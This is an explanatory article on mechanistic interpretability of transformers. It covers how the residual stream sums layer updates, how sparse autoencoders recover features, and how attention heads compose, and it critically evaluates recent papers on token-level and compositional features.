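# Compositional features in transformers: how layers build context-dependent features from tokens, and how each layer's part is measured

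## The transformer as a running sum, and what a compositional feature is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models, including those in ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it scores every token that could come next. The network keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. At first, that vector reflects little except which token is there. A stack of layers then changes it step by step. By the last layer, the vector at "dog" in "hot dog" can raise the scores of "stand" and "bun", which would be unlikely next words after "dog" alone.

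A common account is that early layers detect simple properties of the text and later layers combine them into more specific ones. In this account, a *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents. A *compositional feature* is one that the model computes from other features, at earlier layers or at other positions. For example, "this phrase names a food" would be a compositional feature, while "the current word is 'dog'" would be a simple one.

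The account raises the questions of which features are the starting units, or *primitives*, how the parts of a transformer combine them, and how much any one layer's change affects the output. The answers all depend on the architecture's arithmetic, which is simple, but it is easy to draw conclusions from it that don't follow.

### One token, from embedding to output scores

Suppose the word "dog" in "She bought a hot dog" is a single token. The model is a decoder, meaning that each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "dog" can contain information from "hot", but not the other way around. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the vector at each position the *residual stream*, and later work has kept the name. Its width $d$ ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in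 large ones.

The model first looks the token up in a table with one learned vector per vocabulary entry. That vector is the embedding, $x_0$. Each layer $\ell$ then has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions, and the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time) transforms what is there. Both add their output to the stream:

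$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell, \qquad a_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(X_{\ell-1}))$$

$$x_\ell = x'_\ell + m_\ell, \qquad m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(x'_\ell))$$

Here $X_{\ell-1}$ collects the streams at this position and all earlier ones. The vectors $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are *updates*: what a block adds to the stream. The next layer starts from $x_\ell$ and does the same with its own weights. Substituting each line into the next, through all $L$ layers, gives

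$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

The final vector at "dog" is exactly the sum of the embedding of "dog" and every update added to it. In an 80-layer model, that sum has 161 vectors.

The operation written Norm keeps the numbers in a workable range. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic version, LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, the version in Llama 2 and similar models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In the pre-normalization design, now the usual one, Norm acts on the copy of the stream that a block takes as input and leaves the stream itself unchanged. The original transformer normalized after each addition, which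 rescales the whole running total every time, so the stream is no longer a plain sum of what the blocks added.

At the top, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector $u_w$ for each vocabulary token $w$. The results are the output scores, or *logits*, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. With RMSNorm, and with the learned weights multiplied into $u_w$ to give $\tilde u_w$,

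$$\mathrm{logit}_w = \frac{1}{s}\Big(\tilde u_w \cdot x_0 + \sum_{\ell} \tilde u_w \cdot a_\ell + \sum_{\ell} \tilde u_w \cdot m_\ell\Big), \qquad s = \mathrm{rms}(x_L)$$

So the score for "stand" after "hot dog" also splits into one term per block. These terms are not fully independent, because $s$ depends on the whole final vector, so changing one update slightly rescales all the other terms. Ferrando and colleagues leave out $s$ when they write this split, which hides the dependence. Elhage and colleagues similarly treat normalization inside the network as a variable reweighting, and acknowledge that it makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

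A model with no layers would have only the first term in the bracket, the current token's embedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best such a model could do is approximate bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows the current one ("Obama" after "Barack"). The embedding of "dog" can therefore supply what tends to come after "dog" in general, but any information from the word "hot" has to come from the updates.

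Some recent models depart from the plain sum. DeepSeek-V4, an open model family, keeps several parallel streams $X_l$ and mixes them at every layer according to $X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$, where $F_l$ is the layer and the mixing matrices depend partly on the input (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) replaces the fixed sum with a weighted one in which each layer has its own learned way of weighting all earlier outputs. Kimi built its 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3 on that design. Unrolling either recurrence still gives a sum of block outputs, but with weights that differ from 1 and vary with the input. Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes, do not carry over directly.

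### Features, directions and dictionaries

A model can use a feature only if the feature has some physical form inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that a feature's activation must predict the presence of some concept, and that changing the activation must change the behaviour tied to that concept. For the word "bank", one feature might be that the text means a financial institution and another that it means the side of a river.

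The usual guess is that a feature is a *direction* in the residual stream. For a fixed unit vector $\phi$, the dot product $\phi \cdot x$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a positive multiple of $\phi$ to the stream strengthens it. In the standard example, researchers found a single direction that makes a chat model more likely to refuse requests when added and less likely when removed. Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering with one direction does not show that the model represents refusal only that way. Other features have turned out to be curved or spread over several dimensions, so treating features as directions is a good approximation in many cases but false in some.

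If features are directions, a model might need more of them than it has dimensions. The *superposition* hypothesis is that models store more features than dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions that overlap slightly. On a two-dimensional sheet of paper, three unit arrows at 120 degrees to one another have pairwise dot products of −0.5, so reading one always picks up some of the others. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions with far smaller overlaps. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It remains a hypothesis for large language models, though, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which such mixed neurons appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

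A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to recover the directions. Given an activation vector $h$ from the model, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{out}} z$$

and training minimizes $\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ form a dictionary of directions, typically several times larger than $d$, and $z$ holds the strength of each. The first part of the objective penalizes a bad reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. (Counting the nonzero entries would be the more natural penalty, but the count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training could not use it. The substitute has a cost of its own: it also shrinks the strength of features that are plainly present.) Applied to the stream at "dog", an SAE might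 return 6 times a "food" direction, plus 3 times a "follows the word 'hot'" direction, plus some others and a reconstruction error. The labels come afterwards, from people or programs that look at which texts activate each direction. A readable dictionary is no proof of superposition, since the same method can produce interpretable directions where there is none.

The identity for $x_L$ and an SAE both write a vector as a sum, but the identity separates the parts by *where* they came from and the SAE by *what* they mean. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes a component, such as an attention head, as a place where computation happens, and a feature as a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses. One update can contain dozens of features, and one feature can get its strength from updates by many layers. The identity is exact but the SAE's sum is approximate, and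 much confusion comes from treating the identity's exactness as evidence for an explanation in terms of SAE features.

### Three claims about "hot dog"

The statement that transformers build meaning layer by layer can stand for at least three claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

(a) *The final vector is a sum of updates.* The final vector at "dog" equals the token's embedding plus all the attention and MLP updates. This follows from the architecture, so it holds for "big dog", for "qzx dog", and even for a network with random weights.

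(b) *Later features are functions of earlier features.* At some layer, the model computes a feature for the food at "dog" from earlier features, perhaps "the current token is 'dog'" and "the previous token is 'hot'". The empirical claim is that a small number of nameable variables at one stage determine a nameable variable at the next. The same claim about *vectors* would be true by construction, because each block is a fixed function. One way to test the claim about features is to leave the text alone, remove the "previous token is 'hot'" direction from the stream partway up, and check whether the food feature falls. Swapping "hot" for "big" in the text would not be enough, because the food feature's disappearance would show only that it depends on context somehow.

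(c) *The model's features mirror the part-whole structure of language.* The feature for a phrase would be built from the features for its words, and longer phrases would follow the same nesting. For example, the feature for "cheap hot dog" would come from those for "cheap" and "hot dog", not from those for "cheap hot" and "dog". "Hot dog" itself may be a counterexample, because a hot dog is not a dog and may be cold. A model could use the two tokens as a key to look up a food, without using anything about heat or animals. Claim (b) would then hold for the phrase but claim (c) would fail, even if the same model built its feature for "hot soup" from its features for "hot" and "soup".

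### Why the sum does not establish composition

The identity in (a) holds for any list of vectors $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_L$, since the intermediate terms cancel in $v_L = v_0 + \sum_\ell (v_\ell - v_{\ell-1})$. Even a network that discarded its whole state at every layer and started again would satisfy it, with each "update" equal to the new vector minus the old one. In a transformer, however, each update is the output of identifiable blocks, so a researcher can remove a block and see what happens. This is very useful for testing claim (b), but it is not evidence that (b) is true.

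The additive structure doesn't guarantee that information is preserved or refined, because a block can remove something from the stream by adding its negative. Even careful papers overlook this. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) claims in its background section that the additive structure "ensures that information is preserved and incrementally refined across depth". Elhage and colleagues correctly wrote in 2021 that information persists unless another layer actively deletes it. They also reported hints that some neurons and attention heads do delete information, including neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

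Later blocks don't necessarily use what an earlier block adds to the shared stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that any component can influence any later one because outputs add, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) likens a transformer to a straight-line program in which each layer has access to everything that earlier layers have set. The architecture permits this influence, but whether a given later block responds to a given earlier one depends on the weights. Elhage and colleagues express the direct link as a product, $W_{\mathrm{in}}^{(2)} W_{\mathrm{out}}^{(1)}$, of the earlier block's output weights and the later block's input weights (here the weights of the model itself, not of an SAE). If that product is near zero, the earlier block's output has almost no direct effect on the later block. This could easily happen with attention heads, which often work in subspaces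 of only 64 or 128 dimensions within a much wider stream.

A deep model could have every layer read only the directions that hold the original tokens, and write only to directions that no other layer reads. Its final vector would be a sum of updates that might all matter, but no layer would build on another's output, so the same blocks could sit side by side in a single very wide layer. Such a model might still get "hot dog" right. Elhage and colleagues showed that one attention layer can learn patterns of the form "A … B, then C", where a head at B looks back to A and raises the score of C, and "hot dog stand" would fit. This is composition in one step, straight from tokens to output, while the compositional view requires chains in which later layers build on what earlier layers wrote.

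Real models seem to lie between this caricature and a fully layered program. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed those updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the predicted probabilities about as much. On this small sample, a large part of the network adds updates that affect the answer but have little effect on what later layers compute.

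### How a small update can decide the output

In the same experiments, the late updates were also short compared with the stream they were added to, except in the last few layers. They still mattered because the output depends on how the final vector lines up with the unembedding vectors, and an update's length is a poor guide to its effect on that alignment.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the stream at "dog" has width 10,000 and length 100, so its root mean square is 1 and the final normalization doesn't change it. Suppose also that the only candidates for the next word are "park" (as in "dog park") and "stand", and that the difference $\tilde u_{\mathrm{stand}} - \tilde u_{\mathrm{park}}$ is a vector of length 1. The stream is nearly perpendicular to this vector. Their dot product, which is the gap between the two logits, is −0.5, so "park" leads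 by odds of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6 to 1. The last MLP block then adds an update of length 2 in the direction of the difference. This moves the gap from −0.5 to +1.5, and "stand" now leads by about 4.5 to 1. The update was only 2% as long as the stream, but it reversed the prediction because nearly all of the stream pointed in directions that don't affect the choice between these two words.

Small updates in early layers can also affect the output indirectly, through the blocks above them. An MLP neuron with a threshold stays inactive until its input crosses a certain value. A small update in the direction the neuron responds to can push its input past that value, and the neuron's output may then be large. This indirect effect depends on what the later layers compute, so it can't be determined from the size of the original update or from its direct term in the logits.

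A large update can also have no effect. In a model with LayerNorm, adding the same number to every entry of the stream doesn't change the model's output, however large the number, because every block and the final readout subtract the mean before using the vector.

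## Tokens and dictionary features as candidate primitives

If later features are functions of earlier ones, there must be some primitive features that aren't built from others. Before the first layer, the vector at "dog" depends only on the token (and, in models such as GPT-2, on its position in the text), so the architecture makes token identity a primitive at that point.

Above the input layer, researchers usually take the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one layer as the units that later layers combine. Such a feature could be a poor unit, for example because it detects only a few tokens despite its abstract label, or because it merges properties that the model represents separately.

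### How much of a later vector is the token alone

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They estimated that 35–45% of the features mostly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. They also labelled the first 21 features at layer 8 by hand and found that nine responded to one token or its close variants, such as "told" or "recipe". Several others responded to small groups like "weeks", "months" and "years".

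Part of the reason is that an SAE is trained to minimize its average error over a large body of text, and a few tokens and short phrases make up much of any text. The other part is that the stream at a token often stays close to what it would be without any context. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the vector at the end of a prompt with the vectors that the model produces for each vocabulary token on its own. At every layer, the nearest one belonged to the prompt's actual last token (or a near-identical one) more than 20% of the time, even in a Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. That is far above chance, but it also means that context often moves a vector closer to some other token's vector.

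Their *tokenized SAE* handles the token separately. For an activation vector $h$ at a position with token $t$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{in}}(h - b_{\mathrm{out}}) + b_{\mathrm{in}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{out}} + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t)$$

The new term, $W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t)$, is a learned vector for each vocabulary entry. Training initializes it to the model's activation at that layer when the input is only a start-of-text marker and $t$. For "dog" in "She bought a hot dog", the lookup therefore supplies roughly the layer 8 activation for "dog" alone, and the dictionary has to supply the difference made by the preceding words.

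At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs while using about 25% fewer active features. In a preliminary test with undertrained SAEs on the larger Pythia 1.4B, replacing the layer 12 activations with SAE reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 7.6% for the ordinary SAE and 4.5% for the tokenized one. The paper doesn't report how much of the reconstruction the lookup table provides alone. The closest figure it gives is the dot product of each trained lookup vector with its starting value, divided by the starting value's squared length. This settled at 0.5–0.6 in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 and at 0.4–0.45 in Pythia, so the table kept about half of its starting values and the dictionary supplied the rest.

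The context-free vector for "dog" at layer 8 differs from the embedding of "dog" because it has already passed through the attention and MLP blocks below. It includes anything those blocks add from the token alone, perhaps that dogs are animals. A large share for the lookup would therefore mean that context matters little at that layer, but the model could still have computed a great deal from the token.

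The dictionary features that remain are less tied to single tokens, and fewer than 5% of them activate on any token in isolation. In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features per SAE for complexity, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another, though they acknowledge that the samples are tiny. One of the new features responds to health hazards, another to the object of the verb "keep", and a third only to tokens that occurred earlier in the prompt. Most of the first 25 or so features that they sorted by hand still respond to short patterns, such as the second half of a word or "shown that".

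### What happens when single-token features are removed

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features from six models and found far fewer that respond to only one word. In the same family of GPT-2 small SAEs, only 364 of 294,912 features qualified, or about 0.12%, and 91% of those were in the first layer. (The paper gives 1.48% because it divides a count from all 12 layers by the number of features in one.) This is far below 35–45% probably because the paper defines a token feature more strictly. A feature's second-strongest activation must be at least 30% below its strongest, so a feature that responds equally to "recipe" and "recipes" doesn't qualify. Features for word fragments don't count either.

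Cho and colleagues then tested whether the model uses such features by *ablation*, which means removing something to see what changes. They chose features whose directions lie close to one token's embedding. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the stream, ran the rest of the model, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's token. The logit fell more than it did for comparable features in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one SAE. The effects were modest. On Gemma-2-2B with SAEs from GemmaScope, a collection by Google DeepMind, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.26 lowers a token's odds by about 23%.

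These experiments don't measure whether a later feature, such as the food feature at "hot dog", uses the token feature as an ingredient. A feature for "dog" is active at "dog", so the test measures whether removing it makes a *second* "dog" less likely to come next, which is rarely a sensible prediction anyway. GPT-2 and the Gemma models also use the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so removing a direction close to the embedding of "dog" lowers the score of "dog" almost by arithmetic. To control for this, Cho and colleagues compared the features with others equally close to an embedding. The effect remained in eight of nine comparisons, so arithmetic doesn't fully explain it. Removing early-layer features also disturbed later layers 4 to 16 times as much as removing late-layer ones, which suggests that later blocks respond to the early features. But this disturbance was again measured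 by a readout of the token, and early features have more layers above them to disturb.

The results also differed between SAE collections. After removal, the token kept roughly its former rank in that layer's readout for 96–98% of features from LlamaScope, another public collection, but for only 62–71% of GemmaScope features on the two Gemma-2 models. The paper tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a related DeepSeek model, and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, so the model and the SAE changed together. The abstract incorrectly presents the gap as a difference on the same base model.

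A smaller comparison by Cho and colleagues is more convincing. In two Gemma models, they paired 627 features from one type of SAE with features for the same tokens from another type, and found that removing features of one type disturbed later layers more. Each pair shared the same model and token, so the difference must come from the dictionaries. The effect of ablating a dictionary feature therefore depends partly on how the SAE was trained.

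### Abstract labels and concrete triggers

A label like "reasoning" or "uncertainty" is much harder to check than a label for a single word such as "recipe", because text of that kind has its own vocabulary and the feature may be responding to those words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a common method for finding reasoning features. It compared SAE activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary web text, and kept the 100 features with the largest difference. In each of the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the selected features were highly token-dependent, meaning that 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the feature's total activation. This range is weak evidence about dictionaries in general, because the selection favours features that respond to words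 like "wait" and "let", which are common in worked solutions.

They then inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, and between 23% and 66% by at least 0.8. These percentages are on the high side because each feature was scored with whichever of several insertion methods worked best for it. In two older Gemma-2 models, the insertions had a large effect on at most 8% of the features, so token dependence varies widely.

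Ma and colleagues tested 248 features that the insertions had not activated. They had Gemini 3 Pro write counterexamples, both text without reasoning that activated the feature and rewordings of worked solutions that did not activate it. All 248 features failed, and many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down". The test is demanding, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and a feature could fail even if it detected reasoning correctly most of the time. The paper also doesn't rule out that the models represent reasoning across many features at once.

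A sparsity penalty can produce this kind of result by itself. Suppose that every worked solution adds 1 unit along a direction for some shared cue, such as the word "wait". Everything that differs between solutions adds another vector of length about 1, spread evenly over 100 other directions at roughly 0.1 each. Even if the SAE has a perfect dictionary, with one perpendicular direction for each of the 101, minimizing $\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$ moves every strength towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to exactly zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, but the rest loses about 99% of its squared length. Ma and colleagues prove more generally that the recovered part of the spread-out component shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. So finding a "wait" feature in the dictionary doesn't rule out that the model represents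 much more about the solution.

### Why a dictionary bundles and hides features

Dictionary features might be thought to form a basic lexicon. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) describes a view on which the meaning of "king" would be a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader, but defends a rival view on which words get their meaning from their relations to one another. Dictionary features would form a basic lexicon only if they were atomic, and the training objective gives reasons to doubt that they are.

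Suppose a model stores colour and shape separately, so that a red triangle has 1 unit along a "red" direction and 1 unit along a perpendicular "triangle" direction. A dictionary with these two directions represents the red triangle with two active features, whose strengths add up to 2. If the dictionary also has a "red triangle" direction halfway between them, a single active feature with strength $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41, gives the same vector. Both reconstructions are perfect, so they differ only in their penalty. The penalty is lower for the combined feature, whether it is the number of active features (1 against 2) or the sum of their strengths (1.41 against 2).

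The size of the dictionary limits how many combinations get their own feature. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate features but 100 combined ones, and only frequent combinations reduce the number of active features enough to justify a place. If the training data has many red triangles and few green hexagons, the SAE may learn "red triangle" as one feature but rebuild green hexagons from "green" and "hexagon", even if the model treats the two in the same way.

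*Feature absorption* follows from the same arithmetic. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dictionary with one feature for female names and another for "Lily". Training penalizes having both active at "Lily" more than having one, so the Lily feature's direction comes to include the female-name direction, and the general feature becomes one for female names except Lily. This complicates tests of whether later features depend on earlier ones. If a "hot dog" feature has absorbed "the current token is 'dog'", the token feature is inactive at "hot dog", and removing it there will show no effect even if the model relies heavily on the token.

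Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested something close to this. If dictionary features were independent properties, then the features active at "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", with some for yellow added. In a toy setup with 70 known features, sufficiently wide SAEs behaved this way. For real models, they built 200 series of phrases, each starting from a bare noun and adding up to five adjectives one at a time, and compared which features were active at the noun. They report a substantial mismatch between how much an adjective changes the concept in people's judgement and how much it changes the set of active features. Absorption is one possible cause. Another is that the model itself changes what it stores at "shovel" once it has read "yellow", and then the dictionary would be reporting a real change. (SAEs that allow a fixed number of active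 features can't pass the test at all, since every new feature has to displace an old one.)

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for bundled features directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the dictionary directions of the first, so that each direction became a sparse sum of smaller pieces. For instance, a feature for Einstein split into pieces for scientists, Germany and famous people. This is good evidence that a large dictionary's features are not the smallest available units. However, the smaller pieces aren't necessarily the true units, because the second SAE also has a sparsity constraint and can produce bundles too. The split also doesn't show that the model built the Einstein feature from these pieces. A direction for Einstein has to raise the scores of words about physics and Germany, so it would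 probably overlap with those features even if the model produced the direction from his name in one step.

A different response is to build both general and specific features into the dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs require nested groups of features to reconstruct the activation at several levels of detail, so the general features have to work without the specific ones. The Tree SAE goes further by giving each specific feature a parent and letting it activate only when the parent does. On GPT-2 small, both showed less absorption than an ordinary SAE. With either method, readers may be too quick to treat the dictionary's hierarchy as the model's own hierarchy of concepts.

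Cao and colleagues show that if "parent" means only that one feature is active whenever another is, the resulting pairs can be meaningless. By that test, a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on political words. A feature active on 20% of all tokens, with no discernible meaning, was a parent to most others. They therefore also require the parent's direction to align with the child's concept, and Tree SAEs produced more pairs that pass both tests than the alternatives did. But a Tree SAE satisfies the first test by construction, and the second takes the child's "concept" from a classifier trained to predict when the child feature activates. The tests can expose bad pairs, but they can't show that the model uses the pairs that pass.

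### Composite in the dictionary or composite in the model

A feature can be composite in two senses. Within one layer's dictionary, it is composite if other features can replace it, as "red" plus "triangle" can replace "red triangle". Across layers, it is composite if the model computes it from features at earlier layers or other positions. Neither sense implies the other. A "red triangle" feature may be composite in the dictionary even though no block ever combined colour with shape. The food feature at "hot dog" may be a single direction that no meta-SAE can split, even though the model could only have computed it by combining "hot" with "dog".

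A single layer's activations aren't enough to answer the second question. The vector at layer 8 is a sum, and it doesn't record which blocks wrote which part or what they responded to. All the SAEs described so far learn from such vectors, one layer at a time, so their results are about how best to describe a vector. To find out what the model computed, a researcher has to change something at one layer and measure the effect at another, or trace the weights between them.

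A composite dictionary feature can still be a good starting unit. If the blocks above layer 8 respond to red triangles as a whole, "red triangle" is the right input for an explanation of those blocks, regardless of how a meta-SAE decomposes it, but it is the wrong input if they respond to colour and shape separately. Which case holds depends on the weights of the later blocks, which ordinary SAE training does not use.

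### Adding products to the dictionary

An ordinary SAE adds features up, so each contributes the same direction wherever it is active. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, argue that this forces bundling. A sum of "star" and "coffee" can't distinguish Starbucks from a text that mentions stars and coffee, so an ordinary dictionary needs a separate Starbucks feature. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and adds terms for pairs and triples of active features to the reconstruction:

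$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i\, a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

The vector $b_{ij}$ contributes only when features $i$ and $j$ are both active, and $c_{ijk}$ only when $i$, $j$ and $k$ all are. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate vector for each. PolySAE instead gives each feature a list $u_i$ of typically 64 numbers and sets $b_{ij} = C(u_i * u_j)$, where $*$ multiplies the lists entry by entry and $C$ is a learned matrix shared by all pairs. It builds $c_{ijk}$ for triples in the same way. On GPT-2 small, this adds only about 3% to the number of parameters.

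Across four models and three types of SAE, PolySAE's reconstruction error was lower than the ordinary SAE's in 3 of 12 comparisons, equal in 2 and higher in 7. The differences were mostly small. In principle, PolySAE should reconstruct activations at least as well, since setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero gives an ordinary SAE. If products of features made up an important part of these activations that a sum misses, the error should have fallen. The result is therefore evidence against that idea, or at least against PolySAE's way of capturing those products.

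PolySAE's main positive result is in classification. When Koromilas and colleagues sorted texts by properties such as topic, language or sentiment using only the single most informative feature, PolySAE's features scored about 8 F1 points (out of 100) higher on average than those of ordinary SAEs. Much of this advantage seems to come from concentrating information in one feature. With five features, PolySAE's lead on GPT-2 small with TopK SAEs shrinks from 10.8 points to 2.4, and on Gemma-2-2B the ordinary TopK SAE scores higher, at 84.6 against 77.6. The contribution of the product terms is also unclear, because the published ablation of PolySAE's design choices starts from a version that already has them.

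Some of the pair terms are sensible combinations. One pairs "star" with "coffee" at the word "Starbucks", in a sentence about beer and espresso. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs for how well they matched the concept implied by their two features, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. Koromilas and colleagues also stress that the strength of a pair's term is almost unrelated to how often its two features occur together (a correlation of 0.06), whereas the covariance of an ordinary SAE's features follows it closely (0.82). Some of that difference is to be expected, because covariance and co-occurrence are both computed from activations, while the strength of a pair's term is computed from the decoder's weights.

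The abstract also claims that the learned interaction directions steer the model towards the combined meaning, but the steering experiment didn't use them. To steer GPT-2 towards "Keystone", the name of a disputed oil pipeline from Canada, Koromilas and colleagues added the *ordinary* directions for "canada" and "oil" to the stream at layer 8 and left out the product term. Over 27 such concepts and 324 prompts, this improved the rank of the target word in 71% of cases, and it worked better with PolySAE's directions than with an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. Adding two features was therefore enough to move the output towards a combination of them. The later layers may have combined the two features, which would be composition across layers. Or the two directions may overlap with the unembedding vector for "Keystone", in which case the output could shift without the later layers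 combining anything. Measuring that overlap, or what the later blocks add when both directions are present, would help to distinguish these explanations.

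## How attention adds information from other tokens

The food feature at "hot dog" depends on the word "hot", which is at a different position from "dog". In a standard transformer, only the attention blocks move information between positions. Each block has several *heads* that work in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 small). Each head adds a vector to the residual stream, and the block's update $a_\ell$ is the sum of these vectors.

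### One attention head

Let $x_i$ be the normalized residual stream at position $i$, as the head receives it. The head multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a *query* $W_Q x_i$, a *key* $W_K x_i$ and a *value* $W_V x_i$, each of length $d_h$, usually 64 or 128. To update position $t$, it takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at every position up to $t$. These dot products, after rescaling, are the scores, and a softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1:

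$$s_{t,i} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_i)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad A_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j\le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

The head then averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts the result into a vector of the stream's width:

$$h_t = W_O \sum_{i\le t} A_{t,i}\, W_V x_i = \sum_{i\le t} A_{t,i}\, W_{OV}\, x_i, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

For example, suppose that at "dog" in "She bought a hot dog", one head gives "hot" a score of 2 and the other four words, including "dog" itself, a score of 0. The weight on "hot" is then $e^2/(e^2+4)$, or about 0.65, and each of the others gets about 0.09. The head's output at "dog" is mostly $W_{OV}\,x_{\mathrm{hot}}$, with a little from each of the other words.

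Queries and keys affect only the attention weights, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only the content. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe a head by two matrices, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ for where it attends and $W_{OV}$ for what it moves. They suggest recording the attention weights from one run of the model and holding them fixed in a second. If the normalization is also held fixed, the head's output is linear in the source vectors. For example, if the stream at "hot" is 3 times a "temperature" direction plus 2 times an "adjective" direction, a researcher can calculate each part's contribution at "dog" separately and add the results. But adding information about heat to the stream at "dog" doesn't produce a food feature. It is mostly the MLP blocks that turn the combined information into a new feature.

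Attention weights depend nonlinearly on the residual stream. Each score multiplies features at the destination token by features at the source token, so doubling the matching features at both quadruples their part of the score. With only two source positions, a score lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring position 73% of the weight, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. Because the weights must add up to 1, how much "hot" affects "dog" also depends on every other token the head could attend to.

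A single head is also limited because where it attends is separate from what it writes. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that uses "keep" to predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The content it writes depends only on the source token, "keep", so the head writes the same vector, apart from its length, whether it attends from "in" or from "at". It therefore also raises the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors in one-layer models.

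### How heads in different layers combine

A head in a later layer reads a stream that already contains the outputs of earlier heads. Suppose that an earlier head, head 1, has written $W_{OV}^{1} x_j$ to some position, and that a later head, head 2, reads from there. Head 1 can then influence head 2 in three ways, each with its own matrix product:

| Type | Matrix product | What head 1 changes in head 2 |
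|---|---|---|
| Query composition | $(W_{QK}^{2})^{\top} W_{OV}^{1}$ | the query at the destination, and so where it attends |
| Key composition | $W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}$ | the key at a source, and so which positions attend to it |
| Value composition | $W_{OV}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}$ | the content that head 2 moves |

Elhage and colleagues measure how strongly two heads compose by one of these routes. They take the size of the route's matrix product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), divide it by the sizes of the two matrices in the product, and subtract the value expected for random matrices.

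With value composition, two heads act like a single head with attention weights $A^{2}A^{1}$ and matrix $W_{OV}^{2}W_{OV}^{1}$. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a *virtual attention head*. If each head attends one token back, the pair moves information two tokens forward. Query and key composition don't reduce to a single head, because they change the scores inside the softmax.

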